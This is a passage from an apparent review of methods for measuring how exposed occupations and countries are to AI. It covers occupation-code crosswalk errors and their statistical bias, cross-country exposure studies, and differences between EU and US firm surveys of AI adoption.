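Researchers also use exposure scores to estimate effects, for example whether employment has grown more slowly in exposed occupations. Crosswalk errors change these estimates, and the direction of the change depends on the kind of error.

Random error in the scores makes the effect look smaller. The estimate is the true effect times the reliability, so a true effect of 0.5 is estimated as 0.35 when reliability is 0.7. More data of the same kind would not correct this, because the estimate would converge on 0.35.

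Errors that are not purely random can also make the effect look larger. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, give a general formula for this. They developed it for exposure scores based on AI companies' usage records, but the algebra holds for any imperfect score. Let the measured score be λ times the true score plus noise, and let κ be the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the noise. In a large sample, the estimate approaches

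β × λκ / (λ²κ + 1)

where β is the true effect. With λ = 1, this is the ordinary shrinkage from random error.

A crosswalk with loose links pulls scores towards the middle, which makes λ smaller than 1. Suppose each group's measured score is 70% its own true score and 30% that of an unrelated occupation with the same spread. Then λ is 0.7, κ is about 11, and a true effect of 0.5 becomes 0.60. The estimate grows because measured scores differ less between occupations than true scores do, so the same difference in employment is divided by a smaller difference in exposure. Many studies avoid this inflation by reporting the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, but crosswalk error always shrinks that figure. Here it falls by 8%, much less than the ordinary random error above would suggest.

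Replacing scores with correct group averages does far less harm. If a researcher knows only that a worker belongs to a group whose average score is 0.32, and that average is correct for the group's workers, the estimated effect remains unbiased under two conditions. It is less precise, because the regression cannot use differences within the group. First, the effect must be linear. If employers cut jobs only in occupations with scores above 0.5, a researcher using the group average of 0.32 would miss the 30% of workers who score 0.60 and are affected. Second, the other variables in the regression must not predict which workers in the group do the more exposed work. Education often does, so a regression that controls for each worker's education can still give a biased result.

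Applying US weights to other countries causes a different problem, because the error is larger the more a country's job mix differs from that of the US. The example below uses the same two occupations as before and three invented countries.

| Country | Workers in the occupation scored 0.60 | True group score | Error with US weights | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.56 | 0.00 | −0.16 |
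| B | 60% | 0.44 | +0.12 | −0.04 |
| C | 30% | 0.32 | +0.24 | +0.08 |

With US weights, all three countries get an exposure score of 0.56, and with equal weights all three get 0.40. Either way, the real difference of 0.24 between A and C disappears. If A is rich and C is poor, a regression of exposure on income will understate how steeply exposure rises with income. Adding more countries doesn't remove this bias, because the errors are correlated with income and don't average out.

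Studies can also apply employment weights at the wrong stage. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of US working conditions and AI exposure, converts an older set of scores from the 2010 to the 2018 version of the US SOC and takes the unweighted average when several scores fall on one code. It then runs its regressions with and without employment weights, which is a sensible check on whether small occupations drive the result. But the regression weights apply only after the scores are averaged, so they cannot correct an average in which a tiny occupation counted as much as a large one.

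### How much the choice has mattered

Direct tests are rare, and the ones that exist suggest that crosswalk weights matter little for comparisons between rich and poor countries.

Murugan and colleagues' main scores come from the ILO and already use ISCO-08. To check them, they converted the scores of Eloundou and colleagues from US codes to ISCO-08 through four joins, taking simple averages at each. The correlation between the two sets of scores across two-digit occupation groups was 0.954. It rose to 0.957 when they gave less weight to US codes that match several ISCO codes. This is a weak test, though, because a correlation does not change if the weights shift all scores up or down together. It also covers only one alternative rule, and neither version uses employment weights.

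Country rankings were even more stable. The ranking based on the converted scores had a rank correlation of 0.993 with the original, and one based on another set of US scores had 0.990. These figures reflect both crosswalk errors and differences in how researchers rated the tasks, so the two together barely changed the ranking. This is probably because the share of white-collar workers alone explains 91% of the variation in national exposure. Any crosswalk that separates farmers from clerks will put Burundi near the bottom and Luxembourg near the top.

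A rank correlation of 0.99 across 141 countries corresponds to a typical shift of almost six places. That is unimportant for the gap between Europe and sub-Saharan Africa but enough to reorder countries with similar ranks.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño ran the most complete test. Their index measures the share of task time that AI agents could at least partly take over, and they recomputed it with different weights within each broad occupation group. They also estimated how many percentage points the index rises for each roughly 2.7-fold increase in income per head (one log point).

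| Version | World average | Rise with income |
|---|---|---|
| US weights for high-income countries, Colombian weights for the rest | 35.2% | 7.23 |
| Equal weights within each group | 34.9% | 7.43 |
| Colombian weights for every country | 35.6% | 7.66 |
| ESCO skills in place of O\*NET tasks | 38.0% | 4.66 |

Changing the weights moved the world average by less than half a percentage point and the income slope by at most 6%, which is within its margin of error. Dropping employment weights for the detailed groups altogether had a larger effect, giving a world average of 37.7%. None of these versions uses each country's true mix of detailed groups, so all of them could be wrong in the same direction. The household surveys used to break down the results for Colombia, Brazil, Mexico and Peru record occupations at four digits, so they would allow a direct comparison for those countries.

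The ESCO row is the most worrying because it needs no crosswalk and its slope is more than a third lower. But this version also uses skills instead of tasks, counts each skill equally, and relies on ratings from one AI model instead of two. Using ESCO only for farm, forestry and fishery workers, where O\*NET has few tasks, gave a slope of 6.92, so agriculture explains little of the fall. It remains unclear how much of the rest is due to the crosswalk.

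Results can be less stable when a study uses only a few broad groups. In *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026) examined employment in nine ISCO major groups across 27 European countries. They tested whether more exposed groups grew more slowly in years when a country's hiring of AI specialists rose relative to all hiring. They used ILO scores averaged with Eurostat employment weights, an unweighted version, and their own hand-coded rankings. Every estimate was negative, but they ranged from −0.34 to −1.69, and only two were statistically significant at the 5% level by the more lenient of two methods. This fivefold range reflects the choice of scores as well as the weights.

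Health research also provides evidence that coarser codes need not distort an effect. Epidemiologists often use a job-exposure matrix, a table linking job titles to indices of exposure to hazards at work (*Job-Exposure Matrix*). In *A less detailed job axis in a quantitative job-exposure matrix*, Ohlander, Peters and Kromhout (2025) built one matrix for the detailed ISCO-68 and another for the coarser ISCO-88, both from the same set of about 15,000 measurements of silica dust. They applied both to the job histories in an international lung cancer study and found similar increases in risk with exposure. This is close to the benign case of correct group averages, because they estimated the levels for each classification from the measurements instead of converting finished scores from one list to the other. AI researchers who rely on a crosswalk usually have no such measurements, so the result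 may not carry over to their work.

The choice of rater can matter much more than the crosswalk weights. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's world average was 35.3% when Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated the tasks and 51.4% when Claude Haiku 5.5 did. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), the economist Michelle Yin reports that the share of US occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51% across four AI models that rated identical task descriptions. The estimated effect on local employment was negative with one model's ratings and positive with another's. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) compares six exposure measures in the same regression on employment after 2022 and gets estimates from −0.262 to +0.023. Five of the six lie between −0.262 and −0.197, and the positive estimate comes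 from a measure based on patent text, which seems to capture something different.

A better crosswalk matters most for comparisons between similar countries, for single occupations, and for studies with few groups, but it would not by itself make exposure estimates reliable.

### Statistical corrections

The simplest improvement is to use employment weights from the country itself, or from one with a similar job mix, and to publish the equal-weight results alongside. Kößler and colleagues also suggest checking the range of scores within each merged code before averaging. If the range is wide, a researcher can set a cut-off, remove outliers, use the median, or report a high percentile along with the average. The median works poorly for a national score because medians don't add up to a country's average.

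When the mix of jobs in a group is unknown, a researcher can compute the lowest and highest scores consistent with the data. In the worked example, the group's score must lie between 0.20 and 0.60, so with 10% of employment it contributes between 0.02 and 0.06 to the national score. These bounds are safe, but they become too wide to be useful if the mix is unknown for many groups. Outside information about the mix can narrow them. If national job advertisements or an old census suggest that between 20% and 60% of the group's workers do the higher-scoring job, its score lies between 0.28 and 0.44, and the uncertainty in the national score shrinks from 0.04 to 0.016.

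Yin and Ogut do something similar for regression estimates. They compute the effect once with scores based on AI usage records and once after reweighting the records to match the US workforce, and treat the two results as the ends of an interval. Reweighting cut the estimated effect by 93% for a score based on Claude and by 42% for one based on Microsoft Copilot. The interval contains the true effect only if the remaining, unobserved bias is in the same direction as the bias they can correct. A crosswalk study that used its results under equal weights and employment weights as the ends of an interval would need a similar assumption, because the true mix can lie outside the range between the two sets of weights, as it does in the worked example.

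A researcher can run the analysis with several crosswalks, such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' table and the European Commission's, and report all the results. If the results agree, the choice of crosswalk doesn't matter for that question, though the tables may share errors. If they disagree, the occupations that cause the difference are worth checking by hand. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* offers a more formal method for exposure scores. It tests which measures capture the same underlying quantity and estimates one consensus effect from those that do. Scores converted with different crosswalks could go into the same procedure, provided they don't contain the same errors.

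**Multiple imputation** treats the missing occupational detail as missing data. For each worker in the ISCO group, the researcher draws one of the two US occupations at random, with probabilities based on what is known about the mix, and repeats this to get, for example, 20 complete datasets. The estimate is the average of the 20 results. Its variance is the average variance within the datasets plus 1.05 times the variance between them, where 1.05 is 1 + 1/20. If the standard error is 0.05 in each dataset and the 20 results have a standard deviation of 0.04, the combined standard error is about 0.065. The published margin of error therefore includes the uncertainty about the crosswalk.

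The draws have to use other information about each worker, such as education, industry and pay, and the outcome that the regression will explain. Otherwise, the imputed scores contain random error and the estimated effect shrinks again. Multiple imputation also can't correct the probabilities themselves, so if they come from the US, the result will still lean towards the US mix.

**Weights for lost workers.** Kößler and colleagues list inverse-probability weighting as another option when codes drop out. It gives more weight to workers who have a score if similar workers often lack one. In their data, 59% of college graduates and 67% of other workers had a job control score, so each graduate with a score would count as 1.69 workers and each non-graduate as 1.49. This restores the balance between the two groups, but it doesn't help if the missing graduates do more exposed work than the graduates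 who remain, which may well be the case when whole occupations are missing.

If the errors are random and the reliability is known, a researcher can correct for shrinkage by dividing the estimate by the reliability. An estimate of 0.35 with a reliability of 0.7 becomes 0.5. Reliability is hard to estimate, however. When two scores have independent errors of similar size, the correlation between them equals their reliability. Murugan and colleagues' correlation of 0.954 would then imply that random error shrinks effects by only about 5%. This is probably too optimistic, because the people and AI models that rated the tasks may make the same mistakes, and because the figure applies to about 40 broad groups, while errors are likely to be larger for detailed occupations.

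**Correcting miscoding.** Researchers can also correct errors in the occupation codes themselves. *Confused about Careers?* (2025), a working paper from Denmark's central bank, uses changes in the design of US surveys to estimate how often people in one occupation get the code of another. Correcting for these errors strengthens the relationship between how similar two occupations' tasks are and how often people move between them. The paper also finds that coders tend to confuse occupations with similar tasks. Such occupations usually have similar exposure scores, so a wrong code then changes the score little. However, confusing pairs such as bookkeepers and accounting clerks, which lie in different major groups, puts workers in the wrong major group.

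Countries can also agree on a shared list of occupations before anyone attaches scores to them. *Utilizing a Nordic Crosswalk for Occupational Coding* compares the national lists of Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden with the European version of ISCO-88, for a study of sickness absence among 7 million employees. Each country had between 350 and 372 four-digit codes, but together they had 484 different ones, and some ISCO codes had no counterpart in the national lists. The researchers matched what they could by title, then read the descriptions of the remaining occupations and proposed a common Nordic code for each. Common codes are less detailed, because each group has to be broad enough for every country to fill it, but they make it less likely that a difference between two countries comes from how they classify the same jobs.

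## National exposure scores and differences in tasks between countries

Even with a perfect crosswalk, people with the same code can do different work. An accountant who keeps paper ledgers and one who works in a spreadsheet all day both belong to ISCO-08 unit group 2411. Giving both the same value in a national exposure score means assuming that such differences are small or average out.

Four recent studies deal with this assumption in different ways. One gives each occupation the same score in every country. Another adjusts the scores using surveys of what workers do. A third keeps the scores fixed but tries to reflect each country's mix of detailed occupations, using the mix from similar countries where necessary. The fourth has a language model judge every task separately for each country.

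### The same scores everywhere

Murugan and colleagues take their scores from the ILO's index based on Polish tasks, which it built with NASK, a Polish state research institute. As Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs*, explain, Poland's labour ministry publishes the 29,753 task descriptions, and the country lies between the richest economies and the emerging ones. They rated only whether generative AI could technically do a task, leaving aside whether firms in a particular country have the money or equipment to use it. They worked in four steps:

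1. Workers rated a sample of tasks. Each of 1,640 employed people in an online panel rated 35 tasks from their own major group, from 0 (no potential for automation) to 100 (full potential). After the researchers removed people who mostly answered "don't know", they had 52,558 ratings of 2,861 tasks.
2. Experts from the ILO, NASK and the labour ministry reviewed 608 of these tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, they cut the score for welding from 0.43 to 0.05 and raised the score for drawing up a household budget from 0.37 to 0.64.
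3. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5, compared the workers' and experts' scores and proposed final ones. They then adjusted the other 2,253 tasks in line with similar tasks that the experts had reviewed.
4. A model used these scores as a reference to rate all the Polish tasks, and also the shorter task lists in the ILO's own descriptions of ISCO-08 occupations.

Murugan and colleagues use the scores for the ISCO-08 lists, which contain about 3,300 tasks. The Polish data therefore influenced the ratings, but the tasks come from the ILO's generic descriptions.

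For 91.5% of the tasks, the surveyed workers did not report doing similar work themselves, and half of them had never used generative AI. Gmyrek and colleagues added the expert review partly to compensate for this limited direct knowledge. With the finished index, they estimate that one in four workers worldwide has an occupation with some exposure to generative AI. The share ranges from 11% in low-income countries to 34% in high-income countries.

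Murugan and colleagues combine these fixed scores with each country's job counts. Differences in the mix of jobs explain why Luxembourg has the highest national score (0.37) and Burundi the lowest (0.14). Business and administration professionals and associate professionals account for 38.7% of Luxembourg's total exposure because its financial sector is unusually large. In Burundi, 69.3% comes from subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers, who have low scores but make up most of the workforce.

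The share of workers in white-collar jobs (managers, professionals, technicians and clerks) explains 91% of the variation in exposure scores between countries (R² = 0.91). On the fitted line, a country's score rises by about 0.024 for every ten percentage points of white-collar employment. This corresponds to a gap of about 0.11 between the US, where 61% of workers have such jobs, and India, where 14% do. When Murugan and colleagues counted sales workers as white-collar, R² rose to 0.96. Classifying each occupation group as white-collar or not therefore reproduces almost the whole ranking, though the result depends somewhat on which groups count as white-collar.

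This close fit can't show that tasks are similar across countries. Because each occupation has the same score in every country, countries can differ only in their job mix, so some summary of the job mix is bound to explain nearly all the variation between them. The same caution applies to the study's gender gap. Women are more exposed than men in 126 of 138 countries, but women and men with the same occupation code get the same score, even if the women do more of the paperwork.

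### Scores from workers' own answers

To measure task differences, researchers need surveys that ask people what they do at work. The OECD runs the largest of these, the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC). It tests the literacy, numeracy and problem-solving of adults aged 16 to 65 and asks how often they do tasks such as reading manuals, calculating budgets or giving presentations. Most PIAAC countries are rich. The World Bank's Skills Toward Employment and Productivity survey (STEP) asks similar questions in low- and middle-income countries, but only in towns and cities.

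*Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2025) combines both surveys with a similar one from urban China to cover 53 countries. It starts from an older index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, which rates the AI exposure of human abilities instead of tasks. Memorisation scores 0.84 and static strength 0.28. O\*NET records how important each ability is in each US occupation.

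No survey asks workers in Kenya or Peru how much memorisation their jobs require. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore used US workers' PIAAC answers to estimate how 18 survey questions relate to 35 of these abilities. The questions cover, for example, supervising others, solving problems that take at least 30 minutes of thought, working physically for long periods, and using email, spreadsheets or programming languages. The researchers then applied the US relationships to workers' answers in other countries. A manager who rarely writes emails or gives presentations gets a lower score than one who does so daily, even though both have the same occupation code.

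In the US, the new scores correlate at 0.91 with the original index across two-digit occupations, so the survey questions are a good substitute for the abilities there. Average exposure in the least developed countries is about 0.5 standard deviations of US workers' exposure below the US average with fixed scores, and 0.8 below with scores from workers' own answers. The gap widens most for managers, professionals and technicians. Clerks have the highest exposure in every income group.

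#### How the 78% comes about

Lewandowski and colleagues split each country's gap with the US into parts, and attribute 78% of the variation between countries to differences in tasks within occupations and 22% to the mix of occupations. In a hypothetical example, half of US workers have office jobs with a score of 0.60 and half have other jobs with a score of 0.20, so the average is 0.40. In a poorer country, 20% have office jobs with a score of 0.40 and 80% have other jobs with a score of 0.15, so the average is 0.20.

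| Part of the gap | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Job mix: change in job shares, at US scores | −0.30 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.20 | −0.120 |
| Tasks: change in scores, at US job shares | 0.50 × −0.20 + 0.50 × −0.05 | −0.125 |
| Interaction: the two changes multiplied | −0.30 × −0.20 + 0.30 × −0.05 | +0.045 |
| Total | | −0.200 |

The interaction is positive because the poorer country's office jobs are both less exposed and less common, so their lower scores affect fewer workers than the US job shares imply. Lewandowski and colleagues then attribute 78% of the variance across all countries to tasks, 31% to job mix and −9% to the interaction. The 22% is the sum of job mix and the interaction. Counting the interaction with tasks instead is just as defensible and gives 69% for tasks and 31% for job mix.

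Their sample affects the split more. STEP leaves out rural areas, so they dropped skilled farm, forestry and fishery workers in every country. This group makes up 73% of employment in Mozambique and 0.4% in the US, according to Murugan and colleagues. Leaving it out removes one of the largest differences in job mix between rich and poor countries, so 22% is probably too low for whole economies.

Differences between the surveys may also create some of the gap. STEP often offers fewer possible answers than PIAAC. When Lewandowski and colleagues recomputed the scores using only the detail that STEP provides, the new country ranking had a correlation of just 0.69 with the original, compared with about 0.99 between rankings based on different sets of fixed scores. The survey dates also differ. Eighteen countries have PIAAC data from 2022–2023, while most of the others have data only from 2011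 to 2018. Exposure rose between survey rounds in 12 of the 13 high-income countries where two rounds could be compared, mostly because tasks within occupations changed. The AI ratings of the abilities stayed the same, so the rise reflects changes in work, not better AI. Comparing a country surveyed in 2012 with one surveyed in 2023 therefore mixes this change over time with the difference between the countries.

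The 78% includes everything that differs within a two-digit group. The researchers had to use one-digit groups for Austria, Canada, Estonia, Finland and the Philippines, so the task part includes even more for those countries.

In a separate analysis of the same data, the share of workers who use computers in each sector accounts for 24–45% of the variation in tasks between countries, depending on which other measure of development is in the model. Occupations account for 19%, and education, literacy and other worker characteristics for 17%. These are correlations, but they fit the accountant example, in which a job changes when the office has computers.

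#### Countries without a survey

For 55 more countries, Lewandowski and colleagues predicted scores from national indicators such as income per head, internet use, urbanisation and university enrolment, using a separate model for each major group. This brings the total to 108 countries, 94 of which have usable job counts. The predictions don't go below Kenya's income level, the lowest in the survey data, so countries as poor as Burundi have no score. Because every model uses income per head as an input, the predicted scores are not new evidence that exposure rises with income.

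In the 94 countries, high-income economies have 26% of all workers but 59% of the quarter of workers most exposed to AI. Low- and lower-middle-income countries have 40% of all workers and 62% of the least exposed quarter.

### Borrowing from similar countries

A national score also depends on the mix of detailed occupations within each broad group, which simple averages leave out. Group 26, for example, includes both lawyers and musicians. In *Disruption without Dividend?*, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) of the ILO and the World Bank try to use the actual mix. Their study covers 135 countries with 67% of world employment.

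Where a labour force survey records four-digit occupation codes, each worker gets the ILO–NASK score for their code, and the scores are averaged within each broader group. A country without such data gets the averages of a similar "donor" country. An algorithm picks the donor by comparing internet use, world region, income per head, population and the share of workers in each major occupational group. The receiving country gets the donor's three-digit averages if it has three-digit job counts, and the two-digit averages if it has two-digit counts.

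This is better than assuming equal shares if countries that look alike on these five measures also have a similar mix inside each group. Population size, for example, seems a weak guide to whether a country has more lawyers or more musicians. A simple check would be to hide the four-digit codes of a country that has them, borrow averages from its donor and compare the results, but the paper doesn't report one. The pool of donors is also smaller than the 50 countries the text describes as having four-digit data, since the accompanying list of 49 surveys shows four-digit codes for only 26. For 12 countries, including the US and the UK, it shows one-digit codes.

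With this method, about 32% of workers in high-income countries and 15% in low-income countries are in exposed occupations. The ILO's 2025 estimates, using the same index, were 34% and 11%. The four-point difference for low-income countries is large relative to the ILO's 11%, although the two estimates also use different surveys and countries.

Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler also show that people with the same occupation code differ in how well placed they are to use AI. Shop sales assistants make up 6.7% of employment in Poland and 5.1% in Guinea-Bissau, but nearly all of them have internet access in Poland, compared with 4.3% in Guinea-Bissau. In Mali, 12% of workers are in exposed occupations, but only a tenth of these have internet access, so about 1.2% of the workforce is both exposed and online. For 18 countries without data on internet access, the researchers predicted it from workers'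 characteristics and national indicators. In countries where they could check the predictions, 83% were correct.

#### What the task surveys can support

The study then tests the assumption that an occupation involves the same tasks in every country, using PIAAC data from 31 countries and STEP data from 15. In similarly exposed occupations, workers in poorer countries report less analytical work, such as reading and solving complex problems, and more physical work than workers in rich countries. These data have three weaknesses.

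STEP samples only urban workers. Farmers had to be left out in every country, as in Lewandowski and colleagues' study, and the remaining workers in poor countries are probably more likely to use computers than the rural workers the survey missed. This would make poor countries look more like rich ones than they are.

Another problem is that many STEP respondents skipped questions. On average, 38% did not answer the reading questions, compared with less than 1% in PIAAC. Only the questions on computer use had identical wording in both surveys and almost no missing answers. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler therefore used a method from Caunedo, Keller and Shin. It uses PIAAC data to estimate how computer use relates to reading, creative thinking, personal contact and other kinds of tasks, then predicts those tasks from the STEP answers on computer use. All task scores for the 15 STEP countries are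 therefore calculated from answers about computer use. Caunedo and colleagues found that predicted scores of this kind correlate strongly with scores from the original STEP answers, which is some reassurance. But if computer use goes with analytical work more or less often in Ghana than in PIAAC countries, the scores for Ghana will be wrong.

The data are also coarse. Only seven countries (Belgium, Chile, Czechia, France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain) have PIAAC task data with four-digit occupation codes. The relationship between AI exposure and tasks is broadly similar across these countries, although Chilean workers do more interpersonal work at every level of exposure. All seven are high-income countries, so their data can't be used to check whether a detailed occupation involves the same tasks in rich and poor countries. Comparisons between income groups have to use two-digit codes, which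 means treating finance managers and sales managers, for example, as if they did the same mix of tasks.

Finally, the researchers fitted a model that predicts a two-digit occupation's exposure score from its computer use and its manual, analytical and interpersonal tasks. They then replaced the fixed scores with the model's predictions for each country. With these predictions, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka rank lower, Japan and Singapore rank higher, and exposure follows income much more closely. This agrees with Lewandowski and colleagues' results, but both studies draw on PIAAC and STEP and depend heavily on computer use, so neither independently confirms the other. The 32% and 15% figures above still use the fixed scores.

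### A model's judgement of each country

Surveys reach few poor countries, and repeating them is expensive. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) uses a language model instead. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, labeled each of 18,797 O\*NET tasks separately for 124 countries, which hold 99% of the world's population. This produced about 2.3 million labels.

For each label, the model received a short title for the task, the name of the country and a long set of rules. It rated from 0 to 3 how much of the task could be taken over by technology available around 2026, in ordinary workplaces there and at acceptable quality and cost. Levels 0 and 1 mean no automation or only light assistance. Tasks count as exposed if technology could take over a meaningful part of them (level 2) or a large part (level 3). Exposure covers any technology, including robots and ordinary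 software, and a separate label records whether AI is essential. AI is essential to about 35% of exposed tasks at the low end of the income range and to more than 70% at the high end.

The share of exposed tasks in the *Atlas* runs from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. These figures are hard to compare with those of the other studies because they count each of the American tasks equally, even if nobody in the country does it. Murugan and colleagues hold the scores fixed and let the job mix vary, while the headline figures of the *Atlas* do the reverse. The choice of method matters a lot for China. It ranks first in the *Atlas*, but Lewandowski and colleagues' figures imply that its urban workers' AI exposure is about two-thirds of a standard deviation below the US average.

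When the model labels tasks based on local conditions instead of American ones, 6.7% of task labels change from exposed to not exposed in high-income countries, compared with 43.2% in low-income countries. Occupation rankings are also closer to the US ranking in high-income countries, with a typical correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.76 in low-income countries. But only 7.3% of the total variation in exposure comes from particular occupations being unusually exposed in particular countries. The rest comes from overall differences between countries and between occupations.

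#### What the American task list leaves out

This approach captures the conditions in which people do a task, which a survey of how often they read or use spreadsheets would miss. According to the model's explanations, software can check land titles more easily where a country has a formal registry, and less easily where the work depends on knowing the local office and its brokers. The labels also improved predictions of AI use by firms in 19 of 23 European countries, compared with fixed scores and a measure of AI readiness, which is some outside evidence that they contain useful information.

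But the approach doesn't show which tasks people do. Any work that South Sudanese traders do but no American occupation includes is missing from their country's figure, while thousands of American tasks that hardly anyone there performs are included. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the list can't capture all local variation, especially in informal work. They also link tasks to occupations in the same way for every country. The country labels therefore matter most in low-income countries, where an American task list probably also fits worst.

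Another concern is that the model received only each country's name, so everything else came from its training data, which presumably contain far more about German offices than about South Sudanese ones. It may just be inferring that poor countries automate less. Garg and colleagues find that income per head and internet use are the best predictors of the share of exposed tasks, but this would be true whether the model used detailed information about each country or only general information about its wealth. The better predictions for European firms don't resolve this, because they cover no low-income countries.

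Individual labels also vary with the language model used. A second model agreed with the first on whether a task was exposed in 75.1% of cases. Since about 41% of all labels are "exposed", two models that assigned labels at random in that proportion would agree about 51% of the time. Averages over many tasks are more reliable than single labels, as long as the two models don't make the same mistakes.

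### Fixed or country-specific scores

| Study | What can differ between countries | Countries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murugan and colleagues | Employment in about 40 occupation groups | 141 | Same tasks assumed everywhere |
| Lewandowski and colleagues | Employment and workers' reported tasks | 108, of which 55 predicted | No farmers; uneven surveys |
| Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler | Employment in detailed occupations, partly borrowed | 135, of which 46 have task data | Untested donors; tasks partly inferred from computer use |
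| Garg and colleagues | The model's label for each American task | 124 | Local tasks missing; depends on the model's knowledge |

Murugan and colleagues accept that a software engineer in San Francisco may do different work from one in New Delhi. In a footnote, they suggest that these differences may matter less than the mix of detailed occupations within each two-digit group, but they do not test this.

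If they are right, Lewandowski and colleagues' 78% partly reflects differences in the mix of occupations within each group, not differences in tasks. Suppose that lawyers have a score of 0.5 and musicians 0.2 in every country, and that group 26 consists only of these two occupations. The group's average is 0.41 in a country where 70% of its members are lawyers and 0.29 in a country where 30% are. Lawyers and musicians do the same tasks in both countries, but an analysis with two-digit codes would attribute the whole difference of 0.12 to tasks.

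The available evidence doesn't settle how large this effect is. Murugan and colleagues would expect the similar task patterns seen in the seven countries with four-digit PIAAC data, but all seven are rich. In a test by Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, different assumptions about the mix inside groups changed the relationship between exposure and income by at most 6%. The change would probably have been larger if this mix were the main reason for differences between rich and poor countries. However, their weights came only from the US and Colombia, so the true mix in Ethiopia or Laos could matter more.

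Fixed two-digit scores ignore both the mix of jobs within occupation groups and the differences in tasks between countries, so even if the mix does matter more, that doesn't justify using them. It would be better to collect four-digit job counts in more countries, or at least to borrow them from well-tested donor countries.

Anyone can reproduce fixed scores from public data, and a country's score changes only when its job counts or the index change. Country-specific scores can also change because of a new questionnaire, a different donor or an updated language model. The *Atlas* results suggest that fixed scores lose little accuracy in comparisons between rich countries, although Lewandowski and colleagues find a sharp rise in the exposure of service, sales and clerical work among the very richest. In comparisons between rich and poor countries, the three studies that adjust for local conditions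 all conclude that fixed scores overstate exposure in the poor ones. This is plausible, but the size of the error is uncertain because all three adjustments depend, directly or indirectly, on how much a country uses computers or how rich it is.

A survey could separate the two explanations if it asked the same task questions in rich and poor countries, included rural workers and recorded four-digit occupation codes. Researchers could then split Lewandowski and colleagues' 78% into the part due to the mix of detailed occupations and the part due to people doing different work under the same code. The second round of PIAAC already does this for seven rich countries. Adding even a few low-income countries would test the assumption where it matters most.

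## Firm surveys of AI use

Exposure scores don't measure whether firms use AI, so statistical offices ask them, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. In early 2025, official surveys found that 20% of firms in the EU used AI, compared with about 7% in the US. However, *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that American workers report more AI use than European workers. Much of the contradiction arises because the European survey asked firms about AI use for any purpose, while the American one asked only about its use in producing goods or services.

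### The two official surveys

Official figures on firms' use of AI go back only a few years. In the US, fewer than 6% of firms reported any AI-related technology in the 2018 Annual Business Survey (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, *Who Adopts AI?*, 2026). In 2021, Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, first included AI in its yearly survey of firms' computer use, and it has included AI every year since 2023. National statistical offices run that survey in the 27 EU countries and five others. The US Census Bureau added AI to its Business Trends and Outlook Survey in September 2023.

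| | Eurostat enterprise survey | US Business Trends and Outlook Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | 10 or more employees; no agriculture, mining or public services | Employers of any size outside farming |
| Sample | 157,000 firms in 2025 | 1.2 million firms in six panels; each panel answers every 12 weeks |
| AI question | Which of eight named technologies the firm uses | Whether the firm used AI, with a few examples |
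| Purpose | Any, with a follow-up on seven business functions | Production until November 2025, any business function since |
| Period | Now | The last two weeks |
| Respondent | The person responsible for computing; in smaller firms, the managing director or owner | Not specified |
| Results | Once a year | Every two weeks |

In the European survey, a firm counts as an AI user if it reports using at least one of eight technologies: text analysis; speech recognition; generation of text, speech or code; image recognition; machine learning for data analysis; software that automates workflows or helps with decisions; machines that move autonomously; and, since 2025, generation of pictures, video or sound. With this list, respondents don't have to decide what AI is. A warehouse manager who thinks of AI as chatbots may still tick image recognition because the firm's cameras read parcel labels.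 But a firm whose only AI tool is missing from the list counts as a non-user.

American respondents have to decide for themselves whether a tool is AI, and they may also know less about it. The Census Bureau doesn't say who should answer, although the other questions, such as those on revenue and staffing, call for someone who knows the whole business. Allen reports that 10–11% of respondents answered "Do not know" to the AI question in the last four rounds of 2025.

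Each round of the Census Bureau's survey goes to about 200,000 American firms, and in late 2025 about 20,000 replied. The response rate was also around 10% when the Bureau added a longer set of AI questions, according to the National Academies. Statisticians can correct for the size and industry of the firms that reply, but not easily for an interest in AI that makes a manager more willing to answer questions about it.

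The European survey's results also take much longer to appear than the American survey's. National offices collect the European answers in the first quarter, and Eurostat published the 2025 results on 11 December of that year, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat: Close to 9% of businesses in Bulgaria use AI*. These were still the latest results in early December 2026. The Census Bureau publishes its results in less than three weeks. In the period from 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% of US firms used AI, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page of charts based on the survey by the consultancy Kent Applied. The latest European figure, 20%, is therefore about a year and a half older than the latest American one.

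### Two changes to the American question

On 17 November 2025, the Census Bureau replaced "producing goods or services" in its AI question with "any of its business functions". The rest of the question stayed the same, including the two-week period and the examples, which range from machine learning to voice recognition.

Sources differ on what the Census Bureau meant the old question to measure. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) contrasts using AI in production with using it for simple tasks such as drafting emails. Allen likewise describes the old wording as a deliberately conservative way to capture significant use. But according to Bick and colleagues, the Bureau's explanation of the change suggests that it had always meant to measure AI use more broadly. Expert feedback and tests then showed that respondents took "producing goods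 or services" literally. Either way, the old question left out firms that used AI only to write advertisements.

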